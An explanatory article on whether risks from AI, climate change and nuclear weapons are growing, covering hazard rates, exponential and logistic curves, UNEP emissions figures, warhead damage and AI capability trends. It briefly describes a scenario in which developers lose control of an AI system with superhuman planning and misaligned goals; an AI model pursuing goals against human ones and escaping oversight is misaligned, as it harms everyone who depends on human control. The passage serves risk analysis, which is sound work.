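# Are the risks from AI, climate change and nuclear weapons growing? How their trends are compared and judged

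## What it means for a catastrophic risk to grow

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event or slower process severe enough to harm human civilisation worldwide. Researchers and governments usually count artificial intelligence (AI), climate change and nuclear weapons among these risks, along with pandemics, asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions. Many also make claims about whether each risk is growing or shrinking, and these claims conflict. In 2024, two careful assessments disagreed about climate change. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, judged that the risk had fallen, while Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, expected it to rise.

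Ord, a philosopher, looked only at human extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's prospects. Willis and colleagues, who wrote for the US government at the research institute RAND, looked at the coming decade and counted several kinds of harm that fall well short of extinction. Both could be right, because "growing" can mean more than one thing.

In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways AI could cause a catastrophe. States could use it to fight more destructive wars, or it could lead them to escalate a conflict by accident. It could advance other sciences, such as biology, faster than anyone can govern them. Or developers could build a system with superhuman planning ability and goals that do not match human ones, then lose control of it. Many research leaders think such outcomes highly unlikely, but many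 prominent technologists signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Greenhouse gases drive climate change by warming the planet, which worsens droughts, floods, heatwaves, famines and disease. Warming could reach catastrophic levels if emissions stay high, if the climate responds to them more strongly than expected, or if it passes tipping points, beyond which a change in the Earth system sustains itself. Some scholars conclude that the direct risk of extinction is very low, while others conclude that researchers have left the worst cases dangerously unexplored. Warming may also aggravate other threats.

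Willis and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly. Even more might die in a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, dims the sun for years and ruins harvests. Modellers disagree about how much smoke would rise that high. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave the survivors badly placed to deal with any other threat.

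### The terms

There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, of a tenth of the world's population. A tenth is now more than 800 million people, about eighty times the number of deaths in the first proposal. An estimate of "catastrophic risk" therefore means little unless its author gives the threshold.

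Existential risk is a narrower category, and its definitions also differ. U.S. federal law limits it to outcomes that would end in human extinction. Ord also counts other ways humanity could permanently lose its potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work set off much of the academic research, also used this wider sense.

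Severity is the amount of harm a catastrophe would do if it happened. Willis and colleagues assess four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and reduced human capability, which includes things like health and control over one's surroundings. They did not want to rely on deaths alone because an event could kill comparatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt.

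A driver is a measurable quantity that contributes to a risk, such as carbon emissions, the number of nuclear warheads or the capability of AI systems. It is different from the risk itself, because whether a disaster happens also depends on defences, policies, human decisions and a good deal of luck.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative probability is the chance that it happens at least once by a stated date. Many disagreements about whether a risk is growing come from confusing the two.

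### From a yearly chance to a chance by a date

Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t, and cut the years ahead into short slices of length dt. The chance of getting through one slice unharmed is 1 − h(t)dt. Multiply these chances together for all the slices up to time T, let the slices shrink, and the product tends to exp(−∫h dt). Whatever remains is the cumulative probability:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

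If the hazard rate is a constant 0.5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the integral over ten years is 0.05 and P is about 5%. Over a hundred years the integral is 0.5 and P is about 39%. (P is below 50% because a first catastrophe can happen in a later year only if none has happened before it.) P is higher over the longer period because there are more years in which a catastrophe could happen. The risk has not grown, since the hazard rate is the same in the hundredth year as in the first.

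The cumulative probability of a catastrophe can also become large while the hazard rate falls. If the annual rate fell in a straight line from 0.5% to zero over the century, the cumulative probability would still be about 22%. A forecast of "one chance in five by the end of the century" therefore doesn't show whether the annual risk is rising or falling.

The stated probability of a catastrophe depends on the period it covers as well as the annual rate. U.S. Code provisions passed in 2022 require expert estimates of cumulative risk over thirty years and, separately, a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten. The UK Government, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), gives likelihoods over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious acts, reasoning that malicious threats change faster. A constant risk of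 0.5% a year becomes 1% over two years, 2.5% over five and 14% over thirty, so comparing figures from different sources without converting them to the same period can suggest a trend where there is none.

The probability of a catastrophe before a fixed date can fall even when the annual risk stays the same. At a constant 0.5% a year, the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 is about 31% at the start of 2026. If none has happened by the start of 2050, the chance is then 22%, because fewer years remain.

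### Five things that "the risk is growing" may mean

1. A driver rises. The carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, and each year's emissions add to it, so the concentration can climb even in a year when emissions fall. How much more dangerous the world becomes depends on the climate's response and on how well people protect themselves.

2. The yearly chance rises. The forum post *Stable and Unstable Risks* contrasts asteroids, whose chance of striking is roughly the same every year, with nuclear war, which was plainly likelier during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in quieter times. The arsenals hardly changed in those few weeks. The hazard rate did.

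3. The chance by a fixed date rises. Suppose that a dangerous kind of AI cannot exist before 2060, and that from then on it brings a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe. The chance of one before 2070 is about 5%. If engineers build it in 2040 instead, the chance before 2070 is about 14%, although the present year is no more dangerous than it was.

4. The harm rises, if the catastrophe happens. Ord had kept his estimate of existential risk from nuclear war low partly because no known scientific pathway leads from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction. He now expects the arsenals to grow. Larger arsenals would weaken that reassurance even if war became no likelier.

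5. Our estimate rises. In 2026 the UK Government moved the failure of water infrastructure to its top grade of impact, because further analysis pointed to much worse effects on essential services than it had assumed. The pipes need not have become any weaker.

Different measures of a risk can move in different directions at once. Global warhead numbers fell for decades after 1986, while the yearly chance of war could still rise or fall with each crisis. Probability can also fall while severity rises. If a war becomes half as likely but three times as deadly, the expected toll (probability multiplied by harm) rises by half.

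Harm can increase even if the hazard does not. Risk researchers separate the hazard, meaning the damaging event, from vulnerability, the features of a society that let the event hurt it, and exposure, the ways in which the two come into contact. According to a study of volcanoes in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), factories and transport routes that the world depends on cluster near certain volcanoes, so a fairly modest eruption in the wrong place could do damage on a global scale. A count of eruptions would not capture this danger, and a count of warheads or tonnes of carbon likewise leaves out vulnerability and exposure.

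### Sudden and slow-moving risks

An acute risk is the risk of a sudden event. The UK Government describes acute risks as discrete, limited in time and likely to need an emergency response. It describes chronic risks as continuous challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life over many years, and gives climate change and the evolving impact of AI as examples. Its risk register lists nuclear miscalculation abroad as an acute risk.

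The hazard rate was designed for acute risks, such as nuclear war, where one can ask how likely the event is to start this year. Slow-moving risks have no such starting point. Warming is already under way and doing harm, so the useful question is how much harm will build up by a given date, or how likely the total is to pass some threshold. One can still calculate a hazard rate by treating the crossing of the threshold as the event, but the yearly figure is misleading, because a crossing in, say, 2070 would result from emissions spread over the whole preceding century. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, uses scenarios for such risks instead of the usual probabilistic scoring, on the grounds that scoring is less effective for such systemic and enduring problems. However, scenarios yield no number to compare from one edition to the next.

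The UK Government observes that chronic risks can also make acute risks more likely and more serious, as when a warmer climate makes severe weather more frequent and more damaging. AI is hard to classify as either chronic or acute. Willis and colleagues think it could amplify both sudden dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and slow ones, such as a gradual loss of human say in decisions. Trends in acute and chronic risks need to be measured differently.

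People may notice sudden disasters more readily than slow ones. Beard and Hobson remark that the oldest tale of global disaster, the great flood, features a single overwhelming event sent from outside, and that stories of damage by slow processes inside our own social and technical systems "are just not such good stories". If they are right, public alarm will track acute risks better than slow-moving ones, regardless of which are actually growing.

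### When the world changes and when the estimate does

An estimate of risk can change because the world changed (a causal change) or because someone learned something new about an unchanged world (an evidential change). Ord drew this distinction from two pieces of news about climate change.

One change concerned emissions. Climate scientists use a set of standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100, and many of the direst predictions rest on the highest, RCP 8.5. Ord thinks the world is clearly not on that path and is heading somewhere between the two lowest of the original four. This change was causal because human action, he says, has kept emissions below what they would otherwise have been.

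The other was about climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that follows if the carbon dioxide concentration doubles from its pre-industrial level. For forty years scientists had put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about one chance in six that it was higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. The estimated tail, the unlikely but extreme end of the range of outcomes, became thinner because scientists understood the climate's feedbacks better, not because the climate had become less sensitive.

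The two are harder to separate than they seem. Ord himself says the emissions pathways were chosen somewhat arbitrarily. If the highest pathway was never a realistic picture of a world without climate policy, then part of the good news about emissions is that we have learned the danger was smaller all along, and policy deserves less of the credit.

The narrowed range partly explains how the two assessments of 2024 could reach different conclusions. The range lost half a degree at the top and a full degree at the bottom. This is a relief to someone who worries about extinction, because that risk depends almost entirely on the top of the range. But losing the mild end is bad news for someone who adds up floods, failed harvests and damaged ecosystems. Willis and colleagues also had causal reasons to expect more harm, including rising emissions and the warming still to come from past emissions.

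A risk estimate can change because people learn something new or because the world changes. One commenter on *Stable and Unstable Risks* imagined an asteroid due to strike in 2015 that nobody detects until 2014. The estimated chance of extinction jumps on the day of detection, although the asteroid's course hasn't changed. If engineers then deflect the asteroid, the estimate falls because they have changed its course.

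Years without a catastrophe are evidence that the risk is lower than we thought. Suppose the true hazard rate is constant, and we think it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% a year, so our average estimate is 0.5%. After fifty years without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower rate to about 60%, and our average estimate falls to 0.42%. A chart of our estimate would slope gently downwards over those years, even though the true rate had not changed.

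Governments face the same problem in their risk registers. The UK Government attributes the changes in its 2026 edition to changes in the risks, better understanding of them, and its own work on prevention and resilience. Unlike the other two, better understanding can change a rating when the risk itself hasn't changed, so a higher rating in a new edition doesn't prove that the risk is growing unless the reason for the increase is known.

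### The evidence available

Researchers can estimate the rate of some natural hazards from the past. Geologists have found enough traces of ancient supereruptions for Willis and colleagues to estimate a yearly probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 15,000, which is roughly 0.7% a century. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that puts the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. Neither method works for AI, climate change or nuclear weapons. None of the three has a record of past global catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and the conditions that make them dangerous are too recent for long survival to be much evidence that the risk is low.

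Of the three, nuclear weapons have the longest history as weapons, with two wartime uses in 1945, known arsenals, and a list of crises and false alarms. The physics of blast and heat is well understood, but the effects on climate and harvests are less well understood. We cannot tell from this history how likely a nuclear war is. Even if the true chance of a catastrophic nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Willis and colleagues found published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to above 80%.

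Climate change is measured far better. Scientists track emissions, greenhouse gas concentrations and temperature directly, and their near-term predictions are robust. Predictions for later decades and high temperatures are less reliable because they depend on tipping points and how societies react, and scientists have to use models in place of observations.

The basis for judging risk is weakest for AI. There are tests of what systems can do, a short record of incidents and forecasters' opinions, but Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to use instead. They warn against taking reassurance from this gap, because low confidence in an estimate does not mean the probability is low. For much the same reason, they chose not to centre their comparison on probabilities, even though Congress had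 asked for a forecast in numbers as well as words.

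## Exponential and bounded growth: what the mathematics allows

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period: x(t) = x₀ + ct, where x₀ is the starting value and c is the gain per period. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage in every period: x(t) = x₀eʳᵗ, where r is the growth rate. An exponential quantity has a constant doubling time of about 0.69 divided by r, so with r = 0.5 it doubles every 1.4 periods.

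Bounded growth levels off below a ceiling. The standard model is the logistic curve, which biologists use for a population that is running out of food or space:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is nearly 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is

x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀)e⁻ʳᵗ)

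The curve is steepest at half the ceiling. This is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down.

Most exponential processes eventually reach a carrying capacity, as Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in work on how people judge such growth. So there is usually little doubt that a limit exists, but it is harder to say how far away it is.

### Why early data do not show the ceiling

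Suppose two quantities both start at 1 with a growth rate of 0.5. One grows exponentially, while the other follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100.

| Time | Exponential, r = 0.5 | Logistic, r = 0.5, ceiling 100 | Exponential, r = 0.471 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 148 | 60 | 111 |

At time 4 the first two curves differ by about 6%. If each measurement can be wrong by 10%, nobody can tell which curve produced it. At time 6 the gap is 16%, which may be wide enough to detect if the observer already knows the growth rate, but in practice people have to estimate the rate from the same data. The last column shows an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate. It stays within 6% of the logistic curve up to time 6, then reaches nearly twice its value by time 10. Someone with a handful of measurements,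 each with a 10% error, could not reliably tell at time 6 whether the growth was exponential or logistic.

The ceiling is hard to detect because it has barely slowed growth. At time 4 the logistic quantity has reached 7% of its ceiling, so its growth rate has fallen by only 7%, from 0.5 to about 0.465. With a ceiling of 200, the rate would have fallen by under 4%.

A large error in estimating the ceiling changes the date of the slowdown only modestly. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 200 moves the inflection point from time 9.2 to time 10.6, a delay of one doubling time. If a quantity doubles every year, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the levelling off by about ten years.

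In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) examined how well S-shaped curves predict the future. These curves often fit past data well, but their forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it, because the growth phase contains little information about the later damping. An early fit can easily put the ceiling too low. If chance makes the newest points dip slightly, the best-fitting curve may have its inflection near the present. Because a logistic curve's ceiling is always twice its height at the inflection, that fit would put the ceiling at only about twice the current level.

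Modis, who favours logistic forecasting, lists a bias towards low ceilings among its practical difficulties in *Strengths and weaknesses of the logistic function used in forecasting*. A fitted plateau just above today's level is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to stop.

Researchers disagree about whether growth in AI capabilities has already passed its inflection point. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR fitted an S-curve to its data and put the inflection point far in the future. A later paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight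 months before publication.

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, so the newest models, which have by far the longest horizons, largely determine the curve. METR fits its exponential trend to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives early and recent models equal weight. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but METR did not try to minimise that error, so the comparison provides little evidence that the S-curve is the better model. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and mainly wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

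No plateau has appeared so far. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data through May 2026, when METR last added a model, and still describe the growth as exponential. These data cannot rule out a later plateau.

Ge and colleagues also show how a series of bounded technologies can look like a single exponential. Suppose that overall capability is the product of several components, each of which follows its own S-curve, with the inflections spaced out in time. The product's growth rate is the sum of the components' growth rates, so it drops each time one levels off, but the product keeps growing until the last one does. In their account, language models improved through larger size and more data, and then through training in step-by-step reasoning when those gains faded. If so, the trend will continue only if someone invents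 the next component, and fitting a curve to the old ones can't predict whether that will happen.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed psychology students at Penn State University a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked the students to predict intuitively what the index would be five years after the last figure. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000.

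The students' answers were far lower. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise them with a model in which people multiply from year to year but use only a fraction of the true exponent. For most people the fraction was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If we ignore a second, smaller term in the model, a fraction of 0.2 turns the correct answer of 22,000 into about 400.

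People extrapolate exponential change better when the series falls than when it rises. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach 3 after five more years. About a quarter of the students answered correctly, and the typical student's answer reflected more than half of the true exponent. So square miles per person might convey population growth better than a count of people.

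More data can make people underestimate exponential growth even further. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, by Wagenaar and Timmers, reports an experiment in which 128 students in Leiden saw the same rising curves sampled at three, five or seven points. When the points covered the same five years, students who saw seven gave predictions about a third as large as those who saw three. The experimenters had expected this because they thought people look at the differences between neighbouring points, which shrink as the points move closer together. Updating a chart more often may therefore make the growth it shows seem slower.

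Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls this research flawed. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria also tested other series but published no details of them, and later researchers concentrated on the one famous example. The effect doesn't depend on that example, though. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential growth whether they pointed to a position or named a number.

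People also made this error when the growth was real and affected them. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast surveyed Americans online for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). In one study, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

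In another study, Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. Some then estimated the number fifteen days ahead in one go, while others worked towards it in three-day steps. Those who used steps gave final estimates 173% higher and supported social distancing more. Earlier experiments had found no benefit from going step by step. Steps may have helped here because each one matched the doubling time participants had been given, so they could double the number instead of guessing the growth rate.

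A cautious guess about a real trend is not always too low. The laboratory instructions told students to assume that nothing would interfere with the process, but outside the laboratory something often does. In the worked example above, a prediction of 60 at time 10 is badly wrong if growth is exponential but exactly right if the ceiling is 100.

### Probabilities, hazard rates and exponential growth

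A probability cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. A probability of 1% can double six times, to 64%, but a seventh doubling would take it to 128%.

This limits what people can mean when they say a risk is growing exponentially. The cumulative probability of a catastrophe by a given date can look exponential while it is small, but its growth must eventually slow because a probability cannot exceed 1. The number of deaths is also limited by the number of people alive.

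The hazard rate can grow exponentially for a time. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every two years. The formula for cumulative probability then gives:

| Years from now | Hazard rate per year | Chance of at least one catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 17% |
| 16 | 26% | 52% |
| 20 | 102% | 95% |

The cumulative probability grows almost fivefold from year 4 to year 8, and about fourfold from year 8 to year 12. After that it bends, although the hazard rate goes on doubling as before. (The last hazard rate can exceed 100% because it is an instantaneous rate, like a speed. A steady rate of 102% a year would produce a catastrophe within the year with a probability of about 64%.)

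Even the hazard rate cannot keep doubling forever in practice. Whatever pushes it up, whether the number of dangerous machines or the number of people misusing them, will eventually reach a limit. The doubling may also stop because people respond to the danger or because the catastrophe occurs.

An exponentially growing risk can stay smaller than a constant one for a long time, so comparing risks requires their starting levels as well as their growth rates. If a hazard rate starts at one in a million a year and doubles annually, it takes more than thirteen years to reach 1%. Over the first ten years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 0.15%, compared with 9.5% for a constant hazard rate of 1% a year.

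### From emissions to warming

A risk and one of its drivers can follow curves of different shapes. Climate change is the best-understood example, because physicists can trace several of the steps from driver to risk.

Emissions are a flow and the carbon dioxide in the air is a stock. Oceans and land absorb a little over half of each year's emissions, and the rest stays in the air. So if emissions hold steady, the concentration keeps rising by roughly the same amount each year. To stop the rise, people have to cut emissions to what the oceans and land can absorb.

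According to Dutt and Gonzalez (2011), people tend to assume mistakenly that an accumulation has the same shape as the flow that feeds it, so they expect flat emissions to mean a flat concentration. They argue that this mistake makes climate change seem less serious and encourages people to wait and see.

The next step bends the curve the other way. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by reducing the heat that escapes to space, and climate scientists express this as radiative forcing, in watts per square metre. Myhre and colleagues published a widely used approximation in 1998:

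ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Raising the concentration of carbon dioxide from C₀ to C traps about 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) more watts per square metre. Each doubling therefore adds about 3.7 watts, whatever the starting point. (The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives about 3.9, which includes rapid adjustments in the atmosphere.) Going from the pre-industrial 280 parts per million to 420 adds about 2.2 watts, while another 140 parts per million adds only about 1.5. The gas already absorbs most of the radiation it can at the wavelengths where it absorbs best, so extra gas adds absorption mainly at the wavelengths on either side.

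If the concentration grew exponentially, the forcing would grow only linearly. A logarithm rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so this formula alone does not put a limit on climate risk. Any limit has to come from people stopping their emissions or from the finite amount of fossil fuel.

Warming rises nearly in a straight line with cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Each extra tonne adds less forcing than the last, but oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of it, and these and other effects roughly cancel. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, roughly the present rate, carbon dioxide alone adds about 0.18°C a decade. If emissions fell in a straight line from that level to zero over fifty years, they would still total 1,000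 billion tonnes, and the temperature would rise throughout that period, by 0.45°C in all.

Risk can follow a curve even when temperature rises in a straight line. Suppose we treat the IPCC's range for warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 as a bell curve centred on 0.45°C. The chance that future emissions add at least 1°C is then about 0.2% after 1,000 billion tonnes, 13% after 1,500, 40% after 2,000 and 73% after 3,000. Even at constant emissions, this probability seems to grow explosively at first and then levels off. The bell curve is only an illustration, and the 0.2% figure depends heavily on it.

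The relationship between warming and damage is also nonlinear. Economists often assume that damage rises roughly with the square of warming, in which case 3°C would do four times as much damage as 1.5°C. At high temperatures, this assumption is much less certain than the physics above.

### From warheads to damage

The first warheads in a nuclear arsenal account for most of the harm it could do. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would aim at the largest cities first, so each further warhead would fall on a smaller place.

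Zipf's law is a rough rule that a country's second-largest city has about half as many people as its largest, the third-largest a third as many, and so on. If each warhead destroyed one city, the number of people hit would grow with the logarithm of the number of warheads. Increasing an arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 10,000 would raise that number by about 31%. Cutting the arsenal by 90%, back to 1,000, would lower it by only 24%.

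Real war plans differ from this calculation. Planners may assign several warheads to one target in case some fail, and many warheads are meant for missile silos and bases rather than cities. One warhead cannot destroy a very large city, so the first few targets can take more warheads than the rule allows. The calculation also leaves out fallout and the smoke that could cause a nuclear winter. But extra weapons still generally add less and less harm once they cover the main targets, so a falling warhead count can exaggerate how far the possible harm has fallen.

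The warhead count is an even weaker guide to how likely a war is. A larger arsenal might deter an attack because an enemy could not hope to destroy it all, but it might also frighten a rival into building more weapons or striking early. Damage per war and the number of wars per century are separate trends, and only the damage can be worked out by counting targets.

### From AI capability to danger

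Nobody has a counterpart to the forcing formula for AI. Capability could affect the hazard rate in at least three ways, and the same capability curve would lead to quite different trends depending on which one holds.

The danger could be proportional to capability. More capable systems can carry out more harmful tasks, and people are likely to give them more work where mistakes matter. If capability doubled every year and the hazard rate rose in proportion, a hazard rate of 0.01% would become 0.32% after five years. People who claim that AI risk grows exponentially usually need to assume a link like this, but they seldom state it.

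There could instead be a threshold. The loss-of-control scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes requires a system with superhuman planning ability, and systems well short of that might pose almost none of this danger. If the threshold were at 100 times today's capability and capability doubled every year, the hazard rate would stay near zero for more than six years and then jump, even though capability grew exponentially throughout.

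The danger could also rise and then fall as defences catch up. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it also helps the software's owners repair them. In a simple model, the hazard rate is capability multiplied by the share of weaknesses that remain open. If capability doubles each year and defenders close 30% of the remaining weaknesses each year, the hazard rate rises by 40% a year. If they close 60%, it falls by 20% a year. If defenders start slowly and then speed up, the hazard rate would rise at first and fall later.

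This hopeful pattern depends on defences improving faster than capability, and just following it may not be enough. Suppose that attackers' capability doubles every year and defenders always reach the attackers' level two years late. Attackers are then always four times as capable as the defences they face, while the absolute gap doubles each year. The hazard rate stays flat if it is determined by the ratio, but grows exponentially if it is determined by the absolute gap.

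Researchers have not established any of these links. No AI catastrophe has occurred from which to estimate one, and small incidents may not follow the same curve as large ones. Several years without a catastrophe would count against a proportional link with a high starting level, but they would be equally consistent with a threshold not yet reached and with no danger at all. Different kinds of AI danger may also follow different links. For example, accidents could increase with use, while loss of control might become possible only past a threshold.

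The proportional link also has a problem with the choice of unit. Carbon dioxide has a physical concentration and warheads can be counted, but AI capability has no natural scale. Nguyen and Fithian compared the time people need for METR's software tasks with how difficult AI systems find them. They found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. If the time horizon grows exponentially, a hazard rate proportional to the length of the tasks would then grow exponentially too, while one proportional to their difficulty would grow by about the same amount each year.

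## Measured trends in emissions, warming and warheads

Researchers can estimate tonnes of greenhouse gas, average thermometer readings and count warheads. These measurements usually make it easy to tell whether emissions, temperatures and arsenals are rising or falling over decades, but the change over a year or two is often smaller than the error in measuring it.

### Greenhouse gas emissions

Each autumn the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the world's emissions with the cuts governments have promised under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. It adds up greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, converting each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over a century.

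UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, published on 21 October, put emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reported that this figure is too imprecise to show whether emissions have peaked, levelled off or begun to decline. It is about 0.16 billion tonnes, or 0.3%, lower than in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026). Emissions from fossil fuels still rose slightly, but the total doesn't show this because emissions from land use fell by enough to offset the rise. Part of that fall came from wildfires releasing less gas than in 2024.

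According to the Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025), total emissions grew by 2.3% in 2024, more than four times the average yearly growth of the 2010s, and land use accounted for over half of the increase.

The headline figures from the last three editions suggest a different trend:

| Edition | Emissions in the previous year, billion tonnes | Change from the year before | Warming by 2100, current policies | Warming by 2100, pledges met |
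|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57.1 | +1.3% | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 57.7 | +2.3% | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 58.4 | −0.3% | 2.8°C | 2.6–2.7°C |

The headline totals in successive UNEP editions rise steadily, by just over 1% a year, while the annual changes reported within each edition go from +2.3% to −0.3%. The two measures differ because UNEP revises its figures for earlier years when it gets better data. Its 2026 edition puts emissions in 2024 at nearly 58.6 billion tonnes, up from an earlier estimate of 57.7 billion. That revision is more than five times as large as the fall in emissions from 2024 to 2025, so anyone who compares the headline totals of the two editions will mistake the revision for growth.

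Other researchers have different totals for the same years. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that emissions averaged 54.6 billion tonnes a year over 2015–2024, give or take 5.5 billion. Its figure for 2024 alone is 56.8 billion, as Meteorological Technology International reported. Changes from year to year can be estimated more precisely than the 10% uncertainty suggests, because some errors, such as a wrong conversion factor for methane, repeat every year and mostly cancel when one year is compared with the next. Land-use estimates make these comparisons harder because they fluctuate so much. The paper finds evidence that the growth of carbon dioxide emissions is slowing, which is a weaker claim than that emissions have peaked and is easier to support.

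### Projected warming

UNEP also projects how much the planet will warm by 2100 if governments only continue their current policies. That projection fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), changes in method account for 0.1°C of the fall, and the planned US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. UNEP concluded that the new national pledges had made little difference.

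The 2026 projection is again 2.8°C. Yet changes in US policy raised projected emissions by about 0.9 billion tonnes in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035, which could add 0.1 to 0.2°C of warming, according to Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026). If UNEP measured this increase from its 2025 edition, either other changes offset it or rounding hid it.

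Projected warming if countries meet their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6–2.7°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, attributed the rise to the United States formally leaving the Paris Agreement and to UNEP revising its estimates of past emissions upwards, Daily Sabah reported in *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The revision changed only the estimate of emissions that had already happened. The US withdrawal was a real change, but a change in pledges, which can raise the projection before emissions increase.

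Removing the US pledge also explains most of the apparent narrowing of the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver. UNEP now uses US policies in place of the pledge, so the calculation no longer includes a US gap. Apart from that change, countries made little overall progress in bringing policies into line with pledges, the Mail & Guardian reported.

The fall in projected warming is clearer over a longer period. When countries signed the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for around 4°C, according to the newspaper Dawn. Projections have since fallen by more than a degree. One revision of 0.1°C cannot explain a drop that large, though several in the same direction could explain part of it.

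### Carbon dioxide and temperature

Even if emissions have stopped growing, carbon dioxide is still accumulating in the atmosphere. Instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii recorded an average concentration of 316 parts per million in 1959 and about 425 in 2024. The excess over the pre-industrial level of 280 has therefore quadrupled in 65 years, or doubled about every 32 years. The concentration rose by less than 1 part per million a year in the 1960s and by about 2.5 a year in the last decade.

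Temperature fluctuates much more from year to year. The global average was 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level in 2024 and 1.39°C in 2025, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. Much of the difference came from El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises temperatures worldwide every few years. To filter out such swings, scientists estimate how much of the warming people have caused. Forster and colleagues put human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, higher than in 2024 even though the measured temperature fell. Over 2016–2025 it rose by 0.27°C a decade, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 0.4°C.

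### Has warming accelerated?

From the 1970s, the planet warmed at a fairly steady rate of about 0.2°C per decade. After temperatures broke records in 2023 and 2024, researchers disagreed about whether warming had accelerated, and two papers based on nearly the same measurements reached opposite conclusions.

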